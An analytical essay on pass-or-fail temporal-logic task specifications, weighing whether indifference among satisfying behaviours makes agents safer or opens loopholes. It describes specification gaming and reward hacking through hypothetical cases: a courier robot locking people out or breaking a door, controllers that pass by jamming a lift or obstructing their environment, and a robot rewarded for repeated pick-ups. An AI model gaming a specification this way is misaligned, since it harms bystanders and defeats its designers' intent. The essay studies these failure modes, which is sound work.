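# Boolean task specifications: is indifference among satisfying behaviours a safety feature or a loophole?

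## Pass-or-fail tasks and the behaviours that satisfy them

A Boolean task specification is a rule that marks each behaviour of an agent as satisfying or not satisfying the task. If the task is to deliver a parcel, a robot that takes two minutes and one that takes two hours both pass, and the rule ranks neither above the other. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and error from a numerical reward) often write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Computer scientists first developed it to verify that systems behave as their designers intended.

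Indifference means not ranking the behaviours that satisfy the specification. Some people see it as a safety feature, because an agent gains nothing by doing more than the task. Others see it as a loophole, because the agent may pass in a useless or harmful way, or do anything after it has finished.

### Runs, labels and traces

The usual model of an agent is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with some probability. The agent's rule for acting, called a policy, gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. A run, which reinforcement learning researchers also call an episode, is the result of the agent following its policy once from start to finish.

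Temporal logic works on labels rather than raw states, which may hold thousands of numbers. To produce the labels, the designer picks a short vocabulary of propositions and a labelling function, which lists the propositions that are true in each state. In *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) used seven propositions, including got_wood, used_factory and is_night, for a small grid world modelled on the game Minecraft. A run's trace is the sequence of labels it produces, and the trace alone determines whether the run passes. Bacchiani (2026) points out in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* that labels are the only channel through which a formula can refer to events in the world. If no proposition records whether a lamp is broken, a run in which the robot breaks the lamp will get the same verdict as an otherwise identical run in which it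 does not.

Three operators do most of the work:

| Formula | Reading | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| F p | eventually p | p is true at some step, now or later |
| G p | always p | p is true at every step from now on |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it |

These combine with the ordinary logical symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"). *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) translates several textbook reinforcement learning problems this way. Driving an underpowered car to the top of a hill is F goal. Balancing a pole on a cart is G ¬dropped. A taxi job is F(picked_up ∧ F delivered), which requires the pickup and then the delivery. Reaching a goal square without touching a bad square on the way is ¬bad U goal.

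Rewarding good states and penalizing bad ones can fail to capture a pass-or-fail task, as a small example from Littman and colleagues shows. An agent chooses between two actions. The direct one passes through a bad state for a single step and then always reaches the goal. The risky one usually reaches the goal without entering a bad state, but with probability p it puts the agent in a bad state forever. The designer wants to maximize the chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. The direct action always enters one, so the risky action is right for any p below 1.

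To get this behaviour from rewards, we could give +1 at the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8, which multiplies every reward by 0.8 for each step of delay. The penalty for being stuck forever is then 5r, since 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to 5. At p = 0.1, the risky action has an expected penalty of 0.5r, against r for the direct one, and any r above 0.16 produces the right choice. At p = 0.3, the risky action's expected penalty is 1.5r, so raising r only makes it look worse, and no positive penalty works. The formula ¬bad U goal expresses the wish directly, whatever the value of p.

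### Satisfaction probability

Because the world involves chance, the same policy may pass on one run and fail on another. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run of that policy satisfies the specification.

Satisfaction probability can be turned into an expected reward by giving the agent a reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the formula and 0 at the end of a run that does not. If the satisfaction probability is p, the expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, define satisfaction probability this way, as the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 on passing runs and 0 on the rest. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove the same identity for several agents acting at once, each with its own formula.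 An algorithm built to maximize expected reward can therefore be used to maximize satisfaction probability, though it needs some memory to do so. Ordinary methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state, but whether a run satisfies a formula such as F(picked_up ∧ F delivered) depends on what happened earlier in the run. Adalat and colleagues therefore translate each formula into an automaton, which reads the labels step by step and tracks progress, and add the automaton's state to the state of the world that the agents learn from.

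Discounting easily breaks this identity, though. Suppose a run stops as soon as the agent succeeds and the designer discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which is common. A success after 20 steps is then worth about 0.82 and a success after 40 steps about 0.67, although both runs satisfy the formula equally. Adalat and colleagues show that this kind of discounting adds a preference for earlier satisfaction, and that setting the factor to 1 restores the match. Discounting is also harmless if every run has the same fixed length and gives reward only at the end, since it then shrinks all the rewards by the same factor.

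Some methods depart further from pass or fail by replacing the verdict with a robustness score, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates the formula. This score ranks passing behaviours, so claims about indifference under a plain 0-or-1 reward do not carry over to it. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy that usually passes by a wide margin and sometimes narrowly fails can outscore one that always passes by a small margin. The policy with the best average score may therefore not be the one most likely to do the task.

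### Witnesses, co-safe tasks and vacuous satisfaction

A witness is a behaviour that satisfies the specification. The formula F delivered has an enormous number of witnesses, one for every way of getting the parcel to its recipient, including ways its writer didn't have in mind.

For some tasks, the verdict cannot change after a certain point in the run. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) defines a good prefix as a finite beginning of a trace whose every possible continuation satisfies the formula. A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. F delivered is co-safe because nothing that happens after the parcel arrives can undo the delivery, and Toro Icarte and colleagues remark of formulas like this that what happens afterwards is irrelevant. G ¬collision is not co-safe on an endless run, because a collision could always come at the next step.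 But ¬collision U delivered is co-safe, so a co-safe task can still include a prohibition, provided that the prohibition ends when the goal is reached. Discharge is the moment at which a co-safe task is irrevocably satisfied, after which the formula no longer constrains the agent.

A run satisfies a formula vacuously when some part of the formula doesn't affect whether the run passes. The standard example is G(request → F grant), "every request is eventually followed by a grant". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its if-part is false. On a run without requests, the if-part is false at every step, so the run passes even if the machine is incapable of granting anything.

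That last observation is close to the formal test. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) starts from the idea that a formula holds vacuously if changing some part of it doesn't affect the result. If F grant is replaced with "false", the formula becomes G ¬request, "there is never a request". A run without requests satisfies this too, so the grant clause made no difference. A run with a request and a grant fails the altered formula, so the clause mattered there. Armoni and colleagues apply the idea to whole systems, and Bacchiani applies it to the successful runs of a trained policy.

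According to Armoni and colleagues, a hardware verification group at IBM's Haifa laboratory found that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Checking tools can also help engineers by producing what *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* calls "interesting witnesses".

### The courier and its three plans

A hypothetical courier robot in an office building has one working day to complete the task F delivered. It can follow any of three plans (the numbers are invented).

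Under plan A the robot takes the careful route along the corridor, damages nothing, and succeeds with probability 0.97. Most of the failures happen because people get in its way. Under plan B it breaks a glass door to get through and also succeeds with probability 0.97. Under plan C it locks everyone else out of the corridor and then takes the careful route, which raises the probability of success to 0.995.

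Every successful run is a witness for F delivered, whichever plan produced it. None satisfies it vacuously, because the formula has no trigger condition that could fail to occur and the parcel does reach its recipient. The broken door and the locked-out colleagues do not affect the verdict. Adding a proposition glass_broken to the vocabulary would not change this unless somebody also added it to the formula.

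So the specification is indifferent among passing *runs*. An agent may still prefer some *plans* to others, because plans can differ in their probability of passing even though each run either passes or fails. How the agent uses those probabilities depends on its decision rule, for which there are at least three candidates.

| Plan | Satisfaction probability | Choose freely among exact ties | Maximize satisfaction probability | Accept any plan at 0.95 or above |
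|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful route | 0.97 | ties with B | no | yes |
| B: breaks a glass door | 0.97 | ties with A | no | yes |
| C: locks others out, then careful route | 0.995 | no tie | yes | yes |

Under free choice among exact ties, the agent may pick either of two plans if their satisfaction probabilities are equal. A courier with this rule is indifferent between A and B, so something else has to settle which plan it carries out, perhaps a preference that the designer added or just the order in which the software lists the options. The rule also gives no guidance on choosing between C and the other two, since 0.995 does not tie with 0.97. It would cover the whole decision only if every plan were equally likely to succeed.

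A maximizer picks the option with the highest expected score, which for a 0-or-1 reward is the option most likely to satisfy the task, so it picks C. It would still pick C if locking the corridor raised the probability of success only from 0.97 to 0.9701. So uncertainty about success can bring back the pressure to do more, which indifference seemed to remove. Maximizing is the default in much of the research. Littman and colleagues recommend it for agents with temporal logic tasks, Guo and colleagues define the optimal policy as the one that maximizes satisfaction probability, and the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) searches for policies that do so.

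A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 0.95, it accepts A, B and C. At 0.98, only C would qualify, and the satisficer would lock the corridor just as the maximizer does. When several plans qualify, something other than the task has to determine which one is chosen. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021), for example, the algorithm guarantees a lower bound on the satisfaction probability and optimizes a separate objective subject to that guarantee.

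In practice the designer doesn't know the true probabilities, 0.97 for plan A and 0.995 for plan C, so the threshold rule needs evidence that a plan meets the threshold. Adalat and colleagues use a standard statistical bound for this. After 1,000 test runs, at 95% confidence, the true probability lies within about 0.043 of the observed frequency. If the observed frequencies exactly matched the courier's true probabilities, plan C would narrowly pass a threshold of 0.95 after 1,000 runs (0.995 − 0.043 = 0.952), while plan A would need about 4,600 runs. A cautious satisficer that can run only a limited number of tests might therefore accept C and reject A, even though both meet the threshold.

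Much of the dispute over indifference comes from confusing these decision rules, which the vocabulary makes easy to do. In an online discussion of satisficers, Killian quotes the remark that an agent content with a certain level of *utility* is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, whereas a satisficer is content with a certain level of *expected* utility. In the courier example, an agent that wants only a delivered parcel still prefers a 0.995 chance of delivery to a 0.97 chance, while an agent that wants only an expected score of 0.95 is indifferent between them. Killian then suggests a "satisficer" that tries to maximize the probability of getting above a certain level of utility, which in this setting is equivalent to the maximizer.

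Writing a probability threshold into a specification does not guarantee that an agent will be indifferent to exceeding it either. Adalat and colleagues give their agents requirements of the form P≥0.25[φ], "φ holds with probability at least 0.25", but train them on the acceptance reward, which pushes them to make φ as probable as they can. In a game about claiming territory, an agent with that threshold satisfied its formula on about 92% of test runs.

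A courier that accepts any plan above 0.95 on a pass-or-fail task has no reason to lock the corridor. It also has no reason to avoid smashing the door, and neither does a courier that chooses freely between A and B. A maximizer choosing among these three plans would lock the corridor and leave the glass alone.

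## The case that indifference is a safety feature

Most errands have a natural end. Once a robot has delivered a parcel, the person who requested it wants nothing more from the robot, so a score that stops rising at that point matches what they wanted. People who regard indifference as a safety feature start from this match and draw on an old idea in economics and a newer one about AI.

### Satisficing and bounded tasks

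In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, replacing the usual scale of payoffs with just two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. One of his examples is a person selling a house who counts any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon considered the objection that the seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller may never get to choose between the two prices.

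Under Simon's decision rule, an agent finds a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then looks for an action whose every possible outcome lies in that set. Once it finds one it can stop, because a satisfactory result is assured and no further information could improve the choice. Chess players do something like this when they look for a "good" move without worrying whether it is the best. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for a clearly winning position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

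Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described satisficing models as a way to get good enough decisions with a reasonable amount of computation. Safety was not part of his aim. He also expected people's standards to change, rising when satisfactory options were easy to find. A formula such as `F delivered` sets a fixed standard, so it limits ambition better than Simon's human satisficer does.

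Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed making AI safer by limiting how ambitious its goals are. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining such ideas, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, because more effort always yields more paperclips.

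A pass-or-fail score does not automatically meet this definition. An agent told to fill a cauldron might keep adding water to become slightly surer that it is full. Accepting any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95 does meet the definition, "so far as we know", because ever more laborious policies then don't keep counting as better. Arbital adds that every subprocess of the AI would have to be bounded too. An otherwise bounded agent could fail the definition if one component tried to improve memory efficiency as far as possible.

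### Rewards that stop

If the designer of the courier robot gives it one point per delivery, the second delivery is worth as much as the first, so the robot has a reason to find more parcels, to rush, and to stop people from switching it off. Under F delivered, the first delivery brings the score to its maximum of 1, so a robot that is certain it has delivered the parcel gains nothing from a second delivery or from staying switched on.

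The ceiling also limits what the robot can gain before it delivers. The careful route succeeds with probability 0.97, so even an extreme plan can't raise the expected score by more than 0.03. If the robot instead earned a point per delivery, the possible gain from an extreme plan would grow with the number of parcels it could get hold of.

Rewarding intermediate steps, which designers often do to speed up learning, creates another problem. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each pick-up and 10 for the delivery, in a shift of at most 100 steps. A robot that carries the parcel straight to its recipient collects 11 points, while one that drops the parcel and picks it up again every two steps collects about 50 without delivering anything. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gives a similar example from earlier safety research, in which an office-cleaning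 robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up may learn to make messes to clean.

Now suppose the designer awards a single point when the automaton for F(picked_up ∧ F delivered) reaches its accepting state. It needs only three states: "waiting for pick-up", "waiting for delivery" and "done". The first pick-up moves it to "waiting for delivery". Dropping the parcel and picking it up again leaves it there and earns nothing. Because the task is co-safe, the automaton can enter "done" only once, so no run can earn more than one point. The same argument works for any co-safe formula. It does not cover an endless task such as G F at_charger, "always return to the charger eventually", if the designer awards a point for every return.

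A practical drawback of rewarding an agent only once is that it gets no feedback until it happens to succeed. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, a robot arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order. A conventional reward gave it 5 points for the right order and deducted points for mistakes and for hitting obstacles. The arm so rarely earned anything that it didn't learn a useful policy. Li and colleagues trained their own agents on a robustness score, which gives partial credit.

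Both Li and colleagues and *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) present temporal logic as a remedy for reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designer did not intend. They base the reward on a robustness score, whose sign shows whether a run passed. This makes the reward faithful to the formula, but it still scores some passing runs higher than others, which limits how far their work can support the case for indifference.

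### Violations that speed cannot buy off

A robot must cross a frozen lake without ever falling into a hole, a task we can write as F goal ∧ G ¬hole. A designer using a weighted sum might instead give 10 points for reaching the goal, subtract 0.1 for each step, and subtract a penalty for falling into a hole, which the robot can climb out of. The shortest route takes 10 steps and goes through a hole. The safe detour takes 40 steps on one lake and 80 on another.

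| Scoring rule | Through the hole | Detour of 40 steps | Detour of 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, hole penalty 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Weighted sum, hole penalty 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| F goal ∧ G ¬hole | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a penalty of 2, the robot does best by going through the hole on both lakes. Raising the penalty to 5 fixes the first lake but not the second, where the hole route still scores higher, 4 to 2. Littman and colleagues complained about this sort of problem, saying that designers often have to change reward values whenever the environment changes. The formula ranks the routes correctly on both lakes because a run that enters a hole fails no matter how quickly it reaches the goal.

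Robustness scores can preserve this property. Li and colleagues score a conjunction by its lowest-scoring part. If a robot arm ends up 0.15 inside the goal region but cuts 0.05 into an obstacle on the way, adding the two margins gives 0.10, which looks like a success. The minimum is −0.05, which is a failure, and moving deeper into the goal region can't raise it.

They also tried the method on a two-armed physical robot called Baxter, which learned to put a slice of bread into a toaster. They compared it with a hand-made reward that had three weighted terms, for getting near the slot, keeping away from the rest of the toaster and opening the gripper at the right time. They tuned the weights by hand and reported the best result, but the reward derived from the formula still led to a significantly better policy. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the hand-made reward depending heavily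 on the relative size of its weights. But the comparison favours their method, because they judged both policies by the robustness score and only the formula-based policy had trained on it.

Simon had a version of this idea too. A person comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige but have no common unit for them. Simon suggested setting a threshold for each and accepting only a job that meets them all, so that a high salary can't make up for an unacceptable climate.

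The protection holds within a single run, but an agent that maximizes satisfaction probability can still trade one kind of failure for another across runs. Suppose a fast route reaches the goal 92% of the time and ends in a hole 8% of the time, while a slow route never ends in a hole but runs out of time on 10% of attempts. The agent takes the fast route because it succeeds more often, and falling and running out of time violate the formula equally. A designer who considers falling worse needs an additional constraint, such as a limit on the probability of falling.

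### Room for further wishes

When many policies are equally good, a designer can rule some of them out without hurting performance on the task. The courier's plans A and B both succeed with probability 0.97, so a ban on breaking glass doesn't make delivery any less likely. If the score also included a point for every second saved, plan B might score higher, and the same ban would then conflict with the robot's objective by lowering the best score it could achieve.

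Simon pointed out that his rule doesn't guarantee a unique choice, and he treated this as a gap to fill. He suggested that people who examine options one at a time take the first satisfactory one they find. Advocates of indifference see the gap as an opportunity, since the designer can fill it with a preference for quiet routes, low energy use or plans that a supervisor has approved. Arbital makes the more cautious claim that giving an AI a bounded task would make further safety features more feasible and more useful.

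The designer's freedom to choose among behaviours depends on the agent's decision rule. A maximizer is indifferent only between plans that tie exactly for the best chance of success, and such ties are rare when success is uncertain. If the courier is a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95, the designer can exclude both the broken door and the locked corridor and still have plan A.

### From a flat objective to mild behaviour

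The argument so far follows from definitions and arithmetic, without any experiment. A flat objective gives every passing run a score of 1, so an agent that does more than pass scores no higher.

The larger claim is a conjecture that an agent with a flat objective will behave mildly, choosing ordinary plans over strange and extreme ones. The main argument for it comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people push hard to improve it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) found this pattern in a wide range of environments, where training an agent harder on an imperfect reward often improved performance on the true objective up to a critical point and then worsened it. The paper also gives an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the decline.

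The intuition is that less optimisation pressure means fewer hacks because hacks are harder to find than intended solutions. Suppose that one candidate plan in 10 does the job as intended and one in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the specification. An agent that tries plans in random order and takes the first that passes will choose an exploit about once in a thousand times. If the agent instead has a graded score that ranks the exploit highest, and examines 50,000 plans before choosing, it will find and choose an exploit more than 99% of the time. With a pass/fail score, the agent has no reason to examine more plans once it is sure that one will pass.

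The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed frequencies. If the task is so hard that only one plan in 100,000 does it as intended, while one in 10,000 is still an exploit, the first passing plan will be an exploit about 91% of the time. Taylor (2016) makes this point about Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we build agents that satisfice expected reward. This would work well if the agent considered easy strategies before extreme ones. But an agent told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence might first consider "make as many paperclips as physically possible", which would meet the threshold. Taylor calls the problem of designing agents that try only as hard as necessary "mild optimization" and describes it as wide open.

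The safety argument also tends to conflate a flat objective with limited optimization. Flatness is a property of the target and does not limit how hard the agent or its training algorithm searches. Karwowski's early stopping does limit the search, but a designer could instead run millions of training updates on the score for F delivered, pressing the agent to gain the last fraction of a percent of satisfaction probability. The theorem about stopping early would not protect against that.

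Simon, Arbital and Taylor write about satisficing or bounded goals in general, without relying on temporal logic. Littman and colleagues and Li and colleagues recommend temporal logic for expressing tasks precisely, which is different from making agents mild. According to Bacchiani, researchers using temporal logic in reinforcement learning have mainly studied whether a method improves satisfaction, return, learning speed or generalization. The claim that temporal logic tasks make agents mild therefore combines a safety argument from one literature with formulas from another, and has had little direct testing.

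Google DeepMind was unenthusiastic about the general idea. Its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for making AI with broadly human-level abilities safe, describes the intuition that hacks take more "optimization pressure" to discover than the desired behaviour does. It names satisficers as one response and quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring options, as another. But Google DeepMind expects such methods to reduce performance significantly, because they restrict all of the agent's planning and execution, and it doesn't expect their benefits to justify their drawbacks. It also noted that most of the methods in its discussion of limited optimization had not been tried in frontier systems.

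Defenders of indifference have a reasonable reply for tasks where success is all that anyone wants. Performance beyond a pass has no value in these tasks, so an agent that forgoes it loses nothing. A flat objective still lets the agent plan carefully to get the parcel delivered. According to the same DeepMind paper, restricting AI systems to well-scoped tasks arguably "doesn't leave too much value on the table". This supports only part of the reply, because it concerns the scope of the work rather than how hard the agent optimizes.

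Even on a pass-or-fail task, satisficing can reduce the number of successes. A courier that settles for a 0.95 chance of delivery when 0.995 is available will lose up to 45 more parcels in every thousand. An office could probably accept that to keep its corridors open, but a hospital sending blood to an operating theatre might not. If finding any passing plan takes a long and clever search, the agent needs strong optimization just to pass, and the flat score only removes the reason to keep searching afterwards.

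## The case that indifference is a loophole

A specification usually leaves out much of what its designer wants. People who regard indifference as a loophole start from the fact that an agent with a pass-or-fail objective has no reason to choose the behaviour the designer had in mind over another that also passes.

Their clearest examples come from reactive synthesis, in which a tool takes a temporal logic formula and builds a controller that satisfies it whatever its environment does. The controller doesn't learn by trial and error, so if it does something its designer hates, the behaviour must come from the formula or from how the tool chose among the controllers that satisfy it, unless the tool has a bug.

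The designer may not notice the problem until the controller is running. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, point out that a designer who asks for too much gets an error, because no controller can satisfy the formula. If the designer asks for too little, the tool still returns a working controller, without indicating which parts the formula required and which the tool filled in.

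### Three kinds of unwanted witness

A courier robot could satisfy its specification in an unwanted way by avoiding the event that triggers a requirement, exploiting a broken assumption, or damaging something the formula doesn't mention.

| What goes wrong | Formula | How the courier passes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot avoids the trigger | G(called → F arrived) | It disconnects the call button, so nobody can call it |
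| The assumption fails | G lift_works → F delivered | It jams the lift for a second, then abandons the parcel |
| The robot damages something unmentioned | F delivered | It breaks a glass door on its way to the recipient |

Disconnecting the button and jamming the lift produce degenerate witnesses, which satisfy the specification without achieving what the designer wrote it for. Breaking the door produces a harmful witness, in which the robot does its job but also does damage that the specification doesn't mention.

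Triggers and assumptions both create a loophole because an if-then statement is true whenever its if-part is false. But a broken assumption can excuse the agent from the whole task, not just one response. A robot that avoids one call by disconnecting the button must still answer the next call if somebody reconnects it. If the lift jams for one second, the assumption G lift_works (the lift always works) is false for the whole run, so the robot never has to deliver the parcel, even if the lift works from then on. The same is true if the lift breaks down by itself and the robot could easily have taken the stairs.

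### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Designers write assumptions because few controllers can do their job in every conceivable world. The usual formula is "assumptions → guarantees", where the guarantees are what the controller must achieve. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, score the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Assumptions broken | Assumptions kept |
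|---|---|---|
| Guarantees broken | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantees met | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four outcomes count equally. The bottom-right outcome, which the designer hopes for, counts no more than the top-left one, where everything has gone wrong.

Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a coach who promises a team's owners a win, on the assumption that none of the players suffers an injury. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win the match or by injuring one of the team's own players in the last few minutes. (They note that two football coaches really did attack their own players, in 2012 and 2013, though most likely for other reasons.)

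A coach trying to maximize the chance of keeping the promise should prefer the injury. Suppose that accidental injuries happen in 10% of matches and that an uninjured team wins 60% of the time. Honest coaching then keeps the promise with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, while injuring a player keeps it with certainty. Both kinds of pass have the same value in the table, but the agent prefers the injury because it is easier to bring about.

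The coach's trick also works in a formal specification. Imagine a controller that manages access to a shared printer. A client program sends a request, r, and the controller can answer with a grant, g. Bloem and colleagues give this formula:

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

X means "at the next step". W is a weaker version of "until" that also holds if the awaited event never comes, as long as the condition before it holds forever. So the formula assumes that the client always eventually makes another request, and that after each request it waits for a grant before making another. If both assumptions hold, the controller must issue a grant one step after every request.

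Suppose the controller never grants anything. The client makes a request at step 1, and the controller breaks its guarantee by not granting it at step 2. If the client then waits for a grant, as the second assumption requires, it waits forever, so requests stop and the first assumption fails. Asking again would break the second assumption, and never making a request would break the first. An assumption fails in every case, so the whole formula is true and the controller passes without ever letting anyone print.

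Bloem and colleagues accept that the designer might want this if the client really is an opponent. But engineers usually build large systems in parts, and the assumptions for one part describe what the other parts will do, so a printer controller that forces the rest of its own system to malfunction is useless.

A controller can also exploit an assumption that it did nothing to break. In another of their examples, a flight control system must work correctly on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the assumption has failed and the formula is satisfied whatever happens next, so the controller may stop serving any planes at all. It would be far better to ignore the extra plane or respond a little more slowly. The controller might even be able to serve all 101 planes on time, since the limit of 100 allows for the unlikely case that every plane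 signals an emergency at once.

The tool can produce a system that stops even if it isn't designed to favour stopping. If it is also designed to keep the circuit small, for example, it may save some hardware by leaving out whatever would have handled the 101st plane. The coach, the printer and the airport are all hypothetical, but Bloem and colleagues observe that synthesized systems sometimes stop responding usefully once an assumption has failed, though they don't say how often.

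### Vacuity detection

Hardware engineers ran into a related problem in model checking, where a tool takes a model of a finished design and checks whether every possible run satisfies a formula. If a run fails, the tool returns it as a counterexample for engineers to study. Armoni and colleagues note that most tools return nothing further when every run passes. Engineers therefore scrutinise a pass less than a failure, even when the pass is worthless.

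Beer and colleagues, the IBM hardware group whose experience Armoni and colleagues cite, gave the first formal treatment of vacuous passes in 1997. After a design passes, their method replaces one part of the formula with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy. The replacement is "false" if the part's being true helps to satisfy the formula, and "true" if it makes the formula harder to satisfy, as with the trigger of an if-then statement. The tool then checks the unchanged design against the new formula. If the design still passes, that part of the formula made no difference, because the design would also pass with any less demanding replacement.

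In G(request → F grant), replacing "grant" with "false" gives G ¬request. Replacing "request" with "true" gives G F grant, and a design that satisfies this formula keeps sending grants whether or not anyone has asked.

Beer and colleagues replaced only one part of each formula and handled a restricted class of formulas. *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*, by Kupferman and Vardi, extended the test to every part of a formula and to a more expressive logic.

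Vacuous passes turned out to be common. Beer and colleagues reported from experience that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), Purandare and Somenzi examined a research test set of 588 formulas and 88 models. They found vacuous passes in 100 formulas, which is 17% of the total and 21% of the 470 that passed. These came from 35 models. When they ran the original IBM method on the 411 formulas it could handle, it found only 34, so a less thorough check could miss many vacuous passes.

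One of their models was a floating-point multiplier, checked against a formula stating that multiplying two valid numbers gives a valid result. They altered this formula in 24 ways, and the multiplier satisfied 20 of the altered versions. When they looked into why, they found that the model never set the input that starts a multiplication, and that an overflow could corrupt the most significant bit of the exponent. The multiplier had satisfied the original formula despite both faults.

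Some vacuous passes are harmless, though. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman discuss a traffic light that must eventually turn green whenever a car approaches. Many traffic lights turn green periodically whether or not a car is waiting, so the car doesn't affect whether the formula holds. The checker therefore reports a vacuous pass, even though the light works correctly. After enough false alarms like this, designers start to ignore the reports.

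Ben-David and Kupferman suggest ranking the alarms by how surprising they are, compared with a random run in which each proposition is true with probability ½ at every step. Such a run has probability 0 of never containing a request and probability 1 of containing infinitely many grants. A design that satisfies G ¬request has done something very unlikely, so the engineer should look at that alarm first. *Temporal antecedent failure* defines a narrower kind of vacuity, in which the trigger (here, the request) never occurs, and reports from experience that this kind always indicated a problem. The IBM group's claim that vacuous passes always point to a real problem therefore seems too strong in general but fairly accurate for missing triggers.

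These figures show how often people accidentally write formulas that pass for the wrong reason, not how often an agent would exploit such a formula. The engineers who built the multiplier weren't looking for an easy way to satisfy the formula, whereas a synthesis tool considers any controller that passes.

Vacuity detection catches some of the loopholes in synthesis. In the printer formula, we can replace the guarantee G(r → X g) with "false", which leaves the claim that the assumptions fail. The controller that never grants anything satisfies this on every run, so the checker would raise an alarm. But it would miss the flight controller, because on an ordinary day the assumption holds, so the formula is true only if the guarantee is. It would also miss the courier that breaks the glass door, whose successful runs aren't vacuous. The test only finds parts of a formula that don't affect whether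 it holds, and the door doesn't appear in the courier's formula.

### Forbidding a win by obstruction

Synthesis researchers have also tried to rule out controllers that win by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. Bloem and colleagues review several attempts, including one for Generalized Reactivity(1), a fragment of temporal logic for which synthesis is relatively efficient. It requires the controller to keep its guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its assumptions. This requirement covers only guarantees that a finite run can violate, such as "grant at the next step". The controller that never grants now loses, because it violates its guarantee at step 2, before the client has violated any assumption.

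The loophole reopens if we weaken the guarantee from "a grant at the next step" to "a grant eventually". A controller can then postpone the grant forever without violating the guarantee at any particular moment. When the client gives up or asks again, an assumption fails, and the controller satisfies the specification.

D'Ippolito and colleagues (2013) addressed the obstruction by defining an "assumption-preserving" controller as one that never prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. This definition excludes the useless printer controller whether its guarantee says "next" or "eventually". They also suggested that designers check beforehand whether the environment could fulfil the assumptions whatever the controller did. If so, no controller can win by obstruction. The printer formula fails this test, since a client can't both keep making requests and wait for each grant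 if the grants never come. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, and reasonable designs will often fail it because it's normal for a client to depend on the printer.

Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007) took another approach, in which the tool builds both programs together. The two must meet both sets of requirements when they run together, and each must also meet its own requirements alongside any other partner that meets its own. A controller that never grants fails because no client can meet its requirements next to it. However, the tool may find no solution even when a workable pair exists. Suppose one program must keep raising a signal but never twice in a row, and the other must copy that signal one step later and never stay silent for two steps in a row. Both meet their requirements if the first raises its signal on every second step. But the first could also meet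 its requirements by raising the signal on every third step, and the second couldn't then meet its own, so the method rejects the problem.

All these methods protect the assumptions that the designer wrote down, and none of them would save the glass door.

### Is the formula to blame?

Defenders of pass-or-fail objectives can reply that the formulas in these examples are flawed. The printer formula doesn't need its assumptions. Deleting them leaves G(r → X g), which a controller can satisfy by granting one step after every request, whatever the client does. The controller that never grants fails this formula. The office can protect its door by adding a proposition for broken glass and requiring F delivered ∧ G ¬glass_broken. Both repaired formulas still give every run a pass or fail, so on this view the two-valued verdict didn't cause the problem.

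I find this convincing for the printer, but less so for the airport. If the designer of the flight controller deletes the limit of 100 planes, there may be no controller that satisfies the formula. Bloem and colleagues say that engineers typically add assumptions only when they need them, so they can rarely remove them all.

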